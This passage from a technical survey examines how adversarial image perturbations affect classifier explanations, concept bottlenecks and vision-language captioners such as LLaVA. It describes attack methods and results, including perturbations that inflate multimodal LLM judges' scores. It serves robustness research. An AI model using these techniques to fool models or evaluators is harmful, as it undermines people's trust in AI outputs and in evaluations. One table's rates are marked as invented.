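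*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the curves often cross. As the budget changed, all ten ImageNet models tested moved at least two places in the ranking under the ℓ∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places under the ℓ2 norm.

An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation gives the whole accuracy curve at once, since accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. PGD needs a separate run for each budget, or a binary search on each image, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. Finding the smallest perturbation for both the label and the explanation gives two distances per image. If the label of a grebe changes at 1/255 and a direct attack needs 3/255 to make its explanation false, the explanation is more robust than the label for that photograph.

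The inheritance rate is harder to compare across budgets, because each budget produces its own set of images with changed classes. Suppose the attack changes the class of 400 images at 1/255, and 220 of their explanations fail, or 55 percent. At 4/255, it changes the class of 646 images, and 420 explanations fail, or 65 percent. The rate could have risen even if explanations for the original 400 images got no worse. If 220 of those still fail, the other 200 failures come from the 246 newly fooled images, 81 percent of which have failed explanations. Following the same 400 images through every budget separates the effect of larger perturbations from the effect of different images.

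*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends a second curve, which plots accuracy against attack strength (the number of iterations or queries) at a fixed perturbation budget. If accuracy is still falling at the end of this curve, the attack hasn't finished and the measured failure rate is too low.

### Features or label?

A researcher can't tell from the inheritance rate how a failure reached the explanation. If the explainer takes both features and a label as input, they can find out by saving both for the original image and the attacked one, then running the explainer on all four combinations. Hendricks and colleagues covered one combination, clean features with a wrong label, in their check with wrong species names. The failure rates in the table are invented.

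| | Clean label | Attacked label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean features | 0 percent | 30 percent |
| Attacked features | 50 percent | 65 percent |

The zero follows from step 2, which removed every image with a wrong explanation. (An explainer that chooses words at random may produce a few failures here too.)

The attacked features alone break 50 percent of the explanations, and the attacked label alone breaks 30 percent. These add up to 80 percent, but only 65 percent fail when both inputs are attacked. The simplest reading is that either attacked input is enough to break 15 percent of the explanations, so the sum counts them twice. That would leave 35 percent that fail only because of the features and 15 percent only because of the label.

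This reading assumes that an explanation fails with both attacked inputs exactly when it fails with at least one of them alone. Other patterns would give the same three rates. The 30 percent of explanations that fail with the attacked label alone might all fail with the attacked features alone too, while another 15 percent fail only when both inputs are attacked. Or the two groups might not overlap, if 15 percent of the explanations fail when features and label are mismatched but recover when both are attacked and agree again. A record of the four results for each image would distinguish these cases.

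Based on the table, a repair that supplied the correct label despite the attack could lower the failure rate from 65 to 50 percent, and one that supplied clean features could lower it to 30 percent. The features are therefore the more important route in this example.

The explainer saw almost no mismatched inputs in training, however, because the features of a grebe nearly always came with the label "grebe". The conflict between a gull's features and the label "grebe" may itself make the explainer produce nonsense, which could account for some of the 50 percent. Attacked features paired with the attacked label may be closer to the training data, since both can indicate a gull. As a control, the researcher can pair the features of an unaltered gull photograph with the label "grebe". If the explainer makes false statements about the gull at a similar rate, the conflict probably explains many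 of the failures.

The test needs some changes for other designs. An explainer with its own encoder has a third input to swap, which makes eight combinations. For NLX-GPT, the researcher would supply attacked features and make the model continue from the correct answer. In Wojciechowski and colleagues' pipeline, the label can be swapped separately for the choice of neurons and for the text that GPT-4 receives. CAuSE takes no label, so replacing the encoder with a more robust one is a more useful test.

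### Weak attacks and blocked gradients

A weak direct attack makes an explainer look more robust than it is, just as a weak attack does for a classifier. A weak classifier-only attack is harder to interpret, because it changes the class only on the most fragile images, whose explanations may be more or less fragile than the rest. Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack provides no way to tell whether a defence is strong or the attack is weak. Under the ℓ∞ norm, their combinations of attacks came at least as close to the worst case as AutoAttack did on ten of 13 defences.

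Carlini and colleagues list several warning signs, which apply to explanations with small changes:

- Many small steps should do more damage than one large step.
- The failure rate should never fall as the budget grows.
- Doubling the number of rounds should make no difference. For ImageNet at 8/255, attacks on classifiers generally settle within 100 to 1,000 rounds.
- At half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any photograph into solid grey, so almost every detailed explanation should fail.

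*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies checks of this kind to models that judge how similar two images look. Large perturbations reduced robustness to zero, and extra rounds of attack made no significant difference. Square Attack did no better than the gradient-based attacks.

An attack on explanations will often be new, so a researcher may not know whether it works. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on models that are fragile by design. A researcher could build an explainer that cites a red belly whenever a single sensitive feature is above a threshold, and check that the attack breaks it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that unverified code and unequal amounts of computation also bias robustness tests. Differences in computation could easily bias the comparison here, because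 each round of a direct attack through a language model takes more computation than a round on the classifier, so a researcher who gives both attacks the same computing time may stop the direct attack too soon.

Blocked gradients are a common reason for a weak attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the rounding problem of overconfident classifiers in networks that read images from paper ballots. For another network, the results of Auto-PGD did not change steadily in one direction as the budget grew, which is one of the warning signs above. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem. (The standard version needs a third class, and these classifiers have only two.)

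Explainers have more ways to block gradients than classifiers. Choosing a word, picking the ten most influential neurons and applying a threshold are all steps where a small change in the input usually has no effect and occasionally has a large one. Tramèr and colleagues describe two standard remedies:

- *Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) runs the system as it is, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
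- *Expectation over transformation* (EOT) is for systems that behave randomly. It averages the gradient over several random draws, so that the perturbation works for most of them.

Sampling words can block the gradients that an attack on the explainer needs. An attacker who wants a particular false sentence can often avoid this by feeding the sentence to the explainer word by word and computing the gradient of its probability, which requires no sampling. Researchers can check for blocked gradients by running an attack that doesn't use gradients. If it breaks many explanations that the gradient-based attack didn't, the gradients are probably misleading.

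### Fooled scoring models and easy images

If the attacked image also fools the model that scores the explanations, the researcher may count too few failures. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) tests how well CLIP's text-image match score withstands attack. The attacks raised the scores of bad images and lowered those of good ones, with a budget of only 2/255. CLIP then scored images of pure noise higher than the output of Imagic, a strong image generator.

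Larger scoring models have the same weakness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on three methods that models use to grade images: the probability of answering "yes" to one question, the answers to many small questions, and a written verdict with a rating. Imperceptible perturbations inflated the scores under all three methods.

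Both experiments attacked the scoring model, so they don't show how often a perturbation aimed only at the classifier would also fool it. The risk is greatest when the scoring model shares an encoder with the attacked system, as CLIP would if it scored the output of NLX-GPT. Scoring against the clean image or its annotations avoids the problem.

Selecting images can also bias the result. Step 2 removes the 320 photographs on which the class or the explanation was initially wrong, and the remaining 680 are probably easier than average. Their explanations may have larger margins and be harder to break, so the rates could understate the fragility of explanations for difficult photographs. Reporting all three counts (1,000, 680 and 646) shows readers how much the selection removed.

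Selection is a bigger problem when researchers compare two explainers. Suppose one correctly explains 680 photographs and the other only 400, mostly of birds with obvious markings. The second may have a lower inheritance rate because its images are easier. A fairer comparison uses only photographs that both explainers explain correctly and whose predicted class the attack changes. It also reports each explainer's clean accuracy on the full set.

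## Do attributes and concepts change when the classifier is fooled?

Attributes change when an attack fools the classifier. On photographs of animals, attribute predictions fail almost as often as class predictions, and on birds they fail less often. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up to the painted bunting study, is the closest published test. It includes a classifier-only attack but no noise control and no direct attack. There is less evidence for concept bottlenecks, because the 2026 experiments mostly measure whether the class prediction stays correct under attack, not whether the concepts do.

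### Losses on birds and animals

The attribute model is the matrix from the bunting example, whose attribute scores also yield a second label. Gulshad and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-152 that supplies the features and attacked its ordinary classifier with repeated signed gradient steps. They then passed the features of the attacked images to the attribute model. The attack budgets were 0.01, 0.06 and 0.12, or about 3/255, 15/255 and 31/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

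They scored the attributes by the second label, so an attribute prediction counts as right if its scores together fit the true class better than any other class, even if some individual attributes are false.

The table gives accuracy in percent at ε = 0.01 for CUB (birds), AwA (animals) and LAD, a large mixed dataset that includes fruit. The LAD results under attack come from *Explaining with Counter Visual Attributes and Examples* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2020).

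| | CUB | AwA | LAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 200 | 50 | 230 |
| Attributes | 312 | 85 | 359 |
| Classifier, clean | 81.00 | 93.53 | 80.00 |
| Classifier, attacked | 31 | 70.54 | 50.00 |
| Attribute-based label, clean | 76.90 | 93.83 | 82.77 |
| Points lost by the classifier | 50 | 23 | 30 |
| Points lost by the attribute-based label | about 20 | about 20 | about 30 |
| Ratio of losses | 0.4 | 0.9 | about 1 |

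On adversarially attacked images of birds, the attributes still matched the correct species in about 57 percent of cases, while the classifier was right in only 31 percent.

The ratio of losses narrows the range of possible inheritance rates, but finding the exact rate requires results for each image. In a set of 100 bird photographs, the attack adds 50 classifier errors and about 20 errors in the attribute-based label. If all 20 fall among those 50 photographs, and the attack corrects no attribute predictions, the rate depends on how many of the 50 the attribute model got right beforehand. If it got all 50 right, the attack broke 40 percent of them. The model was already wrong on 23 of the 100 clean photographs, and if those were all among the 50, only 27 correct predictions were left and the attack broke 74 percent of them. The uncorrected rate on birds is therefore between 40 and 74 percent,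 and the same reasoning gives 87 to 100 percent on animals. The rates would be lower if some of the attribute failures fell on images whose class did not change.

### Why did the attributes do better on birds?

Gulshad and colleagues suggest that bird species have many attributes in common, so an attack has to change many of those attributes to change the class. They argue that a few changes are enough for animals.

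This doesn't fit the figures well, because the attribute-based label lost about 20 points on both sets, while the classifier lost 50 points on birds and 23 on animals. The low ratio on birds therefore seems to reflect an unusually fragile classifier more than unusually sturdy attributes.

The attributes arguably did resist the attack, since one that lowered the classifier's score by 50 points should have lowered theirs by more than 20. But shared attributes would be an odd reason for that resistance. If the attribute lists of two species are a distance D apart, a prediction that starts exactly on the true list only has to move a little more than D/2 towards the wrong list to be nearer to it. Species with many attributes in common have a smaller D, so in this respect birds should be easier to confuse.

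Gulshad and colleagues also point out that CUB has more attributes per class than AwA. But LAD has even more attributes than CUB, and its ratio is about 1.

A likelier explanation is that the perturbation is better tailored to the classifier's head than to the attribute matrix, because the attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss. With 200 similar species and about 27 training photographs of each, the classifier may rely on small differences that barely affect the attribute scores. None of the three papers tests this. If a direct attack on the attribute scores also caused a drop of about 50 points, it would show that the attributes are no more robust than the classifier and held up better only because the original attack didn't target them.

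### How far the attributes move

Gulshad and colleagues also measured the size of the change, using images that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when attacked. They kept the 20 percent of attributes that best separated the two classes and compared two distances:

$$d_1=\lVert A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attacked}}\rVert,\qquad d_2=\lVert \phi(y_{\text{true}})-\phi(y_{\text{wrong}})\rVert$$

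A is the predicted attribute scores, and φ(y) is the annotated list for class y. d₁ is how far the prediction moved, and d₂ is how far apart the two classes are. On animals, d₁ was mostly smaller than d₂, which Gulshad and colleagues take to mean that the attributes moved toward the wrong class but didn't reach it. On birds, the two distributions overlapped.

A made-up case with two attributes, "red belly" and "white belly", shows why a partial move can be enough to change which bird is nearest. The painted bunting's list is (1, 0) and the herring gull's is (0, 1), so the distance between them, d₂, is about 1.41. If an attack moves the prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.6), the distance it moves, d₁, is only about 0.71, yet the prediction is now nearer to the gull (0.57) than to the bunting (0.85).

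However, d₁ does not capture the direction of a move. A move from (0.9, 0.1) to (1.4, 0.6) is just as long, but the prediction stays nearer to the bunting. d₁ also depends on the scale of the matrix, which training does not fix because it only requires the right class to score higher than the others. Doubling every entry of the matrix would double d₁ but leave d₂ and the order of the classes unchanged.

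Gulshad and colleagues made a better comparison in the original bunting paper. For most attacked images, the predicted attributes were closer to the wrong class's list than to the true class's. Together with the accuracies, this is good evidence that the attributes move toward the wrong class rather than just becoming noisy.

They may still keep some information about the individual bird. Gulshad and Smeulders took attacked photographs of mallards that the classifier now labeled as red-breasted mergansers, and searched the real merganser photographs for the ones with the most similar attributes. For a male mallard the search returned male mergansers, and for a female it returned females. The sexes look quite different in both species, so the attacked attributes can't have been a plain copy of the merganser list. (This is one illustrated pair, with no count of how often it works.)

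Gulshad and Smeulders regard the change in attributes as useful. If an attack makes the classifier label a cardinal as a pine grosbeak, and the predicted attributes change from "crested head" and "red beak" to "plain head" and "black beak", the user learns which attributes would have led the model to classify the bird as a grosbeak. An attribute model that kept describing the cardinal correctly would not show this, so the explanation has to be wrong when the classifier is.

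### Looking for the wrong attributes in the picture

The object detector, trained on a separate collection of photographs, gives the user some protection because it draws boxes only around the predicted attributes it finds. In the published examples, it found the attributes that the true and wrong classes share. On one attacked bird, it located "brown wing", "long wing" and "long tail", which fit both species, but not "multicolored breast", which fits only the wrong one. On a strawberry misclassified as a mango, it couldn't locate "has nutlets" or "is big". When Gulshad and colleagues forced images into a randomly chosen class, which usually shares few attributes with the true one, the detector sometimes found none of the predicted attributes.

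A missing box could therefore serve as a warning, but it isn't a reliable one yet. Gulshad and Smeulders show one case where the detector drew a box for "black tail", an attribute of the wrong class, in the wrong place. The detector also covers only 400 attributes, and it can fail to draw a box for a true attribute. A researcher would need to count missing boxes on both clean and attacked images to judge the warning, and none of the papers does this. The attacker also didn't try to fool the detector.

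### Adversarially trained networks

Gulshad and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarially trained versions of the ResNet. They trained new attribute matrices on the features from these networks, but the adversarial training targeted only the class prediction.

Adversarial training raised the classifier's accuracy under attack at ε = 0.01 from 70.54 to 92.15 percent on animals and from 50 to 78 percent on LAD. The accuracy of the attribute-based label rose by about 18 points on animals, 22 on LAD and 7 on birds. The attack had lowered it by about 20, 30 and 20 points, respectively, so the training restored roughly 90 percent of the loss on animals, 73 percent on LAD and 35 percent on birds. Some of the remaining loss may not be due to fragility, because adversarial training also tends to lower clean accuracy. On animals, clean accuracy fell from about 93 to 89 percent at the largest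 perturbation budget.

Gulshad and colleagues also report that, with the new network, the attributes of attacked images return to those of the true class. They checked this only on images that the old network got wrong and the new one got right, so the result doesn't cover images that the new network still gets wrong.

To summarise the benefit, they introduce a *robust ratio*. Let f be the accuracy of the ordinary network and fʳ that of the adversarially trained one:

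$$R=\frac{f_{\text{clean}}-f^{r}_{\text{attacked}}}{f_{\text{clean}}-f_{\text{attacked}}}$$

On animals, R is (93.53 − 92.15)/(93.53 − 70.54) = 1.38/22.99, or 0.06, which means the robust network recovered 94 percent of the lost accuracy. The formula gives the fraction of lost accuracy still missing, so a lower R is better, although the paper describes R as the fraction of accuracy that the robust classifier recovers.

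The mix-up may have reversed two of the paper's conclusions. The first is that birds are easier to make robust than animals. The paper describes the improvement for birds as about "31% higher" than for animals. Taken literally, this means 31 points more than the animals' gain of about 21. The robust network would then score 83 percent on attacked birds, which is hard to believe because the ordinary network scores 81 percent on clean ones. If the phrase means a gain of 31 points, accuracy under attack is 62 percent and R is 19/50, or 0.38. In that case, the training recovered only 62 percent of the accuracy lost to the attack on birds, so birds were harder to make robust than animals.

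The bunting paper's figures seem to contradict the second conclusion, that the classifier becomes easier to make robust as the perturbations grow. For animals at ε = 0.12, the paper reports about 5 percent accuracy without adversarial training and 83 percent with it. If these figures are for the ordinary classifier, as they seem to be, R is about 10.5/88.5, or 0.12. That is twice the value at ε = 0.01, so the recovered share fell from 94 to 88 percent.

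### How much weight the attribute results can bear

The attack is the weakest part of the experiment. At about 3/255 it left the animal classifier with 70.54 percent accuracy, whereas the stronger attacks on CLIP reduced accuracy to zero at 2/255. For the same reason, the 92.15 percent for the adversarially trained network probably overstates its robustness. A stronger classifier-only attack would fool the classifier on more images and might also change the features more, so the ratios of 0.4 and 0.9 could rise or fall.

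Nobody attacked the attributes directly, so the 57 percent on birds is only an upper bound on their robust accuracy. Nobody tested random noise either. At ε = 0.01, noise would probably break few attribute predictions and the correction for it would be small, but at ε = 0.12, with changes of up to 31 steps out of 255, the correction could matter.

### Three places to attack a concept bottleneck

The word "concept" appears in the names of very different attacks. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, designed attacks on concept bottlenecks and similar models, and proposed a defence based on adversarial training. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change the image to alter either the class or the concepts from attacks that change the concept scores to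 alter the class. An attack can also change the concepts without changing the class. A study from 2026 adds attacks on the codes that a generator turns into images.

| What the attacker changes | The picture | A changed label means |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, within a small budget | looks the same | an error |
| The codes of an image generator | may show a different bird | an error, or a correct response to the new picture |
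| The concept scores inside the model | stays exactly the same | the class depends on those scores |

### Does a concept layer make the class more robust?

Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that bottlenecks kept more of their class accuracy under weak to moderate attacks. Sinha and colleagues stressed that the concepts themselves are unstable. Both of these earlier findings can be true, although they seemed to disagree, because the first is about the predicted class and the second is about the concepts.

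Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from those behind *CARE* and *ReMoS*, tried to reconcile the two in *Interpretable but Fragile?*. They compared a standard ResNet-50 classifier with a bottleneck built on the same network. The images came from a generator that turns a list of random numbers, the *latent code*, into a picture of a bird. Partway through, the generator represents 15 concepts as pairs of numbers, and swapping a pair switches a concept on or off. Zhang and colleagues could change an image gradually by disturbing the latent code, or make a meaningful change by disturbing the concepts. They used only images on which the two models agreed and treated the shared answer as correct, so both models start at 100 percent accuracy.

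The bottleneck was slightly less stable than the standard classifier under random disturbances. Latent noise of size 0.05 changed the label on 27.1 percent of images for the standard classifier and 31.4 percent for the bottleneck. Switching one randomly chosen concept changed the label on 42.7 percent for the standard classifier and 45.0 percent for the bottleneck. The bottleneck did worse at all nine settings, but only one difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. That result is doubtful because the test treats five random subsets as independent, although they may share images.

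Zhang and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss through the generator and the classifier together. The table gives the percentage of images that kept their label.

| Attacked code | Budget | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8 | 23.5 |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72 | 60.5 |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44 | 41 |

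The bottleneck was more robust to attacks on the latent code and less robust to attacks on the generator's concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept layer shifts a model's sensitivity from one kind of change to another without reducing it overall.

The figures support this only weakly. They are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 images, so the gap in the last row would be six images. The lead under latent attacks is larger, at up to 15.5 points, but strangely, the model with this lead does worse under random latent noise. This can happen, but blocked gradients would produce the same pattern. An attack without gradients, or one with the DLR loss, would have helped to rule them out.

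The standard classifier did slightly better than the bottleneck under randomized smoothing, which avoids the problem of weak attacks. With latent noise of 0.10, the smoothed standard classifier kept its label on 81.7 percent of images, with an average certified radius of 0.103, compared with 77.2 percent and 0.092 for the bottleneck. Against switched concepts, the average certified radius on birds was below 0.01 concepts for both models, so almost no bird's label was certified against even a single switched concept.

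Zhang and colleagues also suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful when the classes are similar. They added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10, a set of ten everyday categories. Under latent noise of 0.3, the standard ResNet-50 changed its label on 8.0 percent of images and the bottleneck on 6.1 percent. But with DenseNet-161 in place of ResNet-50, the standard model changed its label on 6.7 percent and the bottleneck on 10.0 percent. The bottleneck was also no better on the 200 bird species, which are similar to one another too. The choice of network seems to matter at least as much as the similarity of the classes.

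A changed label isn't always a failure in these experiments. If the generator gives a red-bellied bird a white belly, a good classifier may have to change its answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't replace tests with pixel perturbations.

They did measure how far the bottleneck's own concept scores moved. On average, the share of changed labels followed this distance more closely than it followed the number of concepts switched in the generator. We would expect this if the concepts and the class fail together, but averages over many images don't show how often a changed label came with a false concept.

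### Why a shift in concept scores is not a pixel attack

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, attacks the concept scores themselves. If the final stage is linear (unlike that of a neural probabilistic circuit), no search is needed. Suppose the correct class y leads class t by a margin β, and their weights are w_y and w_t. The shortest shift that removes the lead is

$$\delta=\frac{\beta}{\lVert w_t-w_y\rVert^2}\,(w_t-w_y),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert=\frac{\beta}{\lVert w_t-w_y\rVert}$$

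With three concepts, a margin of 1.2 and a weight difference of (2, −1, 2), the shift is about (0.27, −0.13, 0.27), which has length 0.4. A slightly longer shift in the same direction changes the class.

The encoder doesn't appear in this calculation. An attacker who can only change pixels still has to find an image that produces the shifted scores, and there may be none within the allowed perturbation. The formula may also give scores below 0 or above 1, which the model can't output. So an easy shift in concept scores doesn't prove that a pixel attack exists.

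Sridhar connects the two kinds of attack with a Lipschitz bound. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a concept shift of length s requires a pixel change of at least s/L. The bound is correct but weak, because the minimum it sets can be far smaller than the change an attacker is allowed. If L were 100, a value chosen for illustration, a concept shift of 0.46 would require a pixel change of at least 0.0046, while a budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of about 6.

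A longer concept shift doesn't always take a larger pixel change, although Sridhar states a theorem that it does, by at least the difference in length divided by L. One counterexample is an encoder with two inputs, whose first concept is 0.1 times the first input and whose second concept equals the second input, so that L = 1. Raising the first concept by 0.5 takes an input change of 5, but raising the second by 1 takes a change of only 1. So making a model harder to attack through its concept scores doesn't necessarily make it harder to attack through its pixels.

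The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a long minimal shift. Sridhar tested it on 15 of the 200 CUB species, with a ResNet-18 and 312 concepts.

| Weight of the added term | Accuracy (%) | Reported length of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3 | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9 | 49,129,937 |

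The abstract reports a length of over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 percent, but no row of the table has both. The model that loses two points of accuracy has a length of 14.30, and the model with a length of 4,249.58 loses more than ten points.

The largest values can't be minimal shifts. Each image has 312 scores between 0 and 1, so no two images can be further apart than √312, or about 17.7. The model is right on 61.6 percent of images from 15 species, so it must give different labels to different images. A straight line from one image's scores to those of an image with another label must cross a boundary, so a shift of at most 17.7 is always enough to change the label. The error probably comes from the default formula in Sridhar's algorithm, which requires the target class to lead every other class by exactly the same amount. An attacker only needs the target to come first,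 which can take a much shorter shift.

Sridhar's evidence from pixel perturbations consists of two pictures. In one, a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255) makes the ordinary bottleneck classify a black-footed albatross as a least auklet, but SPECTRA does not make this error. In the other, noise of up to 0.4 makes the ordinary bottleneck, but again not SPECTRA, classify a sooty albatross as a Laysan albatross. Both budgets are far larger than the 4/255 used in the ImageNet tests. Sridhar does not report robust accuracy for either model or count how many displayed concepts became false.

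## Do generated sentences fail when only the vision encoder is attacked?

Generated sentences fail when an attack targets only the vision encoder. In captioning systems from the last few years, pixel changes of at most 2/255, computed without the language model, lower the caption score by about 90 percent. The damage is much smaller if the attacker targets another output, such as the answer to a question.

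Most of this evidence concerns captions and answers rather than explanations. Like many sentence explainers, a captioner uses a language model to write from an encoder's features. But it doesn't explain a classifier's decision, so these experiments can show whether a sentence is still correct about the image, not whether it is faithful to a classifier.

The attacker perturbs the image until the encoder's features change, without using the language model. The researcher then runs the altered image through the whole system and reads the generated sentence. Any errors the attack causes in the sentence must come through the changed features.

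### Early captioning networks

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked captioners that pair an image classification network with an LSTM. They picked a target photograph and trained a generator network to produce a perturbation δ that shrinks

$$\lVert \phi_j(x+\delta)-\phi_j(x_{\text{target}})\rVert^2$$

where φ_j gives the features at the hidden layer that the LSTM reads. If the features match, the LSTM should describe the target photograph instead of the real one.

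The smallest budget was 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 6/255. At that budget, the captioner Show-Attend-and-Tell gave 39.3 percent of the attacked images exactly the target's caption, and 74.6 percent a caption at least loosely similar to it (a METEOR score above 0.15). The figures for the simpler Show-and-Tell were 31.9 and 71.3 percent. The generator takes a fixed random pattern as input rather than the photograph, so apparently one perturbation has to work for every image of a class. An attack computed separately for each image would probably do better.

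Aafaq and colleagues also built a plain captioner and scored it against human captions. At the same budget, its CIDEr score fell from 77.0 to 23.6, while BLEU-1, which counts single shared words, fell only from 65.3 to 48.7. BLEU-1 probably fell less because even captions of unrelated photographs share words such as "a", "man" and "on", although Aafaq and colleagues take the smaller drop to mean that the words overall don't change much.

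Their most useful comparison for measuring inheritance is with an earlier attack called Show-and-Fool, which Hongge Chen and colleagues published in 2018. One version of it targeted only the classification layer of the image network, so it was close to a classifier-only attack. As Aafaq and colleagues report the results, it produced the intended change in the caption in 22.4 or 34.5 percent of cases, depending on the method. Their own attack on the hidden layer succeeded in 66.7 percent of cases at the largest budget. (Their detailed results give 64.1 percent for the captioner in question, and 66.7 percent for the other one.)

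Show-and-Fool used a looser test of success than the other paper, which makes the gap more striking. But both tests count only captions that changed as the attacker wanted. Captions can also become false in other ways, so the share of false captions after the attack on the classification layer may have been well above 34.5 percent.

### Captions collapse at 2/255

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests captioners that are large vision-language models, which follow written instructions about an image. Three of them, OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, use CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that lost all its accuracy as a classifier in *Robust CLIP*.

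CLIP cuts the image into patches and computes a vector for each one, called a *patch token*. It also computes a single summary vector, the *class token*. A zero-shot classifier compares the class token with the class names, while the language models here read the patch tokens. VEAttack therefore makes the patch tokens as different as possible from the original ones:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ -\cos\big(E_{\text{patch}}(x+\delta),\,E_{\text{patch}}(x)\big)$$

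It solves this with 100 rounds of PGD and needs no label, caption or question. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Task | Measure | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | CIDEr | 104.8 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Captions (Flickr30k) | CIDEr | 71.6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Answers about text in images (TextVQA) | accuracy, % | 33.3 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Answers to general questions (VQAv2) | accuracy, % | 66.2 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
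| Is a given object present? (POPE) | F1 | 78.1 | 51.9 | 49.0 |

On COCO at 2/255, the score fell from 79.7 to 7.5 for OpenFlamingo, from 115.5 to 10.8 for the smaller LLaVA and from 119.2 to 11.2 for the larger one. The clean scores cover all the test images and the attacked scores cover only 500, but that difference can't explain drops this large.

Captions generated under attack are mostly unrelated to the picture. Mei and colleagues show examples in which the new caption mentions a bear, food or a game controller that isn't in the picture.

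Answers to questions hold up better than captions. Mei and colleagues suggest this is because the models pay less attention to the image when answering, but the difference they measured is small, with an average attention to the image tokens of 0.08 for answers and 0.10 for captions. Guessing probably matters more, since a model can get many yes-or-no questions right without using the image. Similarly, a sentence explainer that still receives a correct label could do well by writing a typical description of the species.

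Mei and colleagues didn't test random noise, but one of their transfer experiments partly serves as a substitute. They computed perturbations on the encoders of two other models, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, and showed the images to the smaller LLaVA. Even at 16/255, LLaVA's caption scores were 114.5 and 119.4, about the same as on clean images. Changing the pixels is therefore not enough to make LLaVA's captions fail, because the perturbation has to suit the encoder.

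The paper also gives a lower bound on how much an attack on the vision encoder changes the language model's input. If a linear layer with weights W connects the encoder to the language model, and the patch tokens move by a distance d, then the language model's input moves by at least σd, where σ is the smallest singular value of W. For the smaller LLaVA, σ is about 0.6, so a movement of 10 in the features becomes a movement of at least 6. The bound can't show that the generated sentence becomes false, because the language model's output may not change when its input moves in that direction.

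### What happens if the attack targets something else?

An attack on the patch tokens targets the captioner's input. A classifier-only attack targets the class, which for CLIP means the class token. Mei and colleagues report several attacks with other targets on the smaller LLaVA, and the table gives the model's CIDEr score on COCO at ε = 4/255.

| Target of the attack | Caption score |
|---|---|
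| none | 115.5 |
| answers to VQAv2 questions, through the whole model | 58.5 |
| answers to OK-VQA questions, through the whole model | 43.8 |
| match between the class token and the user's instruction | 41.8 |
| class token | 25.5 |
| patch tokens (VEAttack) | 7.1 |
| captions, through the whole model (Auto-PGD) | 13.1 |
| captions, through the whole model (several attacks combined) | 3.1 |

The combined direct attack lowers the score only slightly more than VEAttack does, so an attacker loses little by ignoring the language model. The single direct attack lowers the score less than VEAttack does, which suggests that it is too weak.

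The rows near the top are more informative about inheritance. The attack on VQAv2 answers reduced their accuracy from 74.5 to 25.3 percent, but captions produced by the same encoder and language model kept half their score. If the answer had been a class name and the caption an explanation, we would call this partial inheritance. An inheritance rate based on VEAttack would overstate inheritance when the attacker only wants to change the class.

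Mei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why the class token is a worse target. In their derivation, an attack on the class token moves the patch tokens at most about 3/√n times as far as it moves the class token, where n is the number of patches. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 256 patches, so the bound is 3/16, or about 0.19. The 3 assumes that a certain weight matrix has a norm close to 1, but they measured 1.23, which raises the bound to about 0.25. The derivation also covers only one layer and assumes that every patch receives nearly equal attention, so the measured scores are better evidence than the bound.

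This suggests that an explainer's fragility depends partly on where its language model gets its features. The explainer in CAuSE reads the same features as the classifier's head, so an attack on the class changes its input directly. The attack has a less direct effect on an explainer that reads patch tokens.

The next step is to attack images so that CLIP misclassifies them, then caption those images. Mei and colleagues attacked CLIP as a classifier, but with a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 59.1 to 0.4 percent when the attack targeted the class scores and to 4.7 percent when it targeted the patch tokens. Attacking the patch tokens therefore usually causes misclassification too. The results don't show how often an attack that causes misclassification also makes the caption wrong.

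### One perturbation, several language models

If fragility came from the encoder alone, two captioners with the same encoder should fail about equally often. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), they didn't. (This is yet another group whose first author is a Zhang.)

The attack uses CLIP ViT-L/14 and tries to concentrate the damage where it matters:

1. GPT-4o writes a short caption of the clean image.
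2. A heat-map method finds the image regions that best match the caption.
3. PGD moves the image's features away from the clean ones and from the caption, with extra weight on the patches that match each noun phrase. Pixels in the matching regions may change more than others.

The stated budget of 8/255 is an average over the image, not a maximum. With the reported settings, a pixel three times as relevant as the average may change by (0.2 + 3 × 0.8) × 8/255, or nearly 21/255. Spreading the budget evenly across pixels made the attack somewhat less damaging, lowering the failure rate for LLaVA's captions from 55.4 to 48.8 percent.

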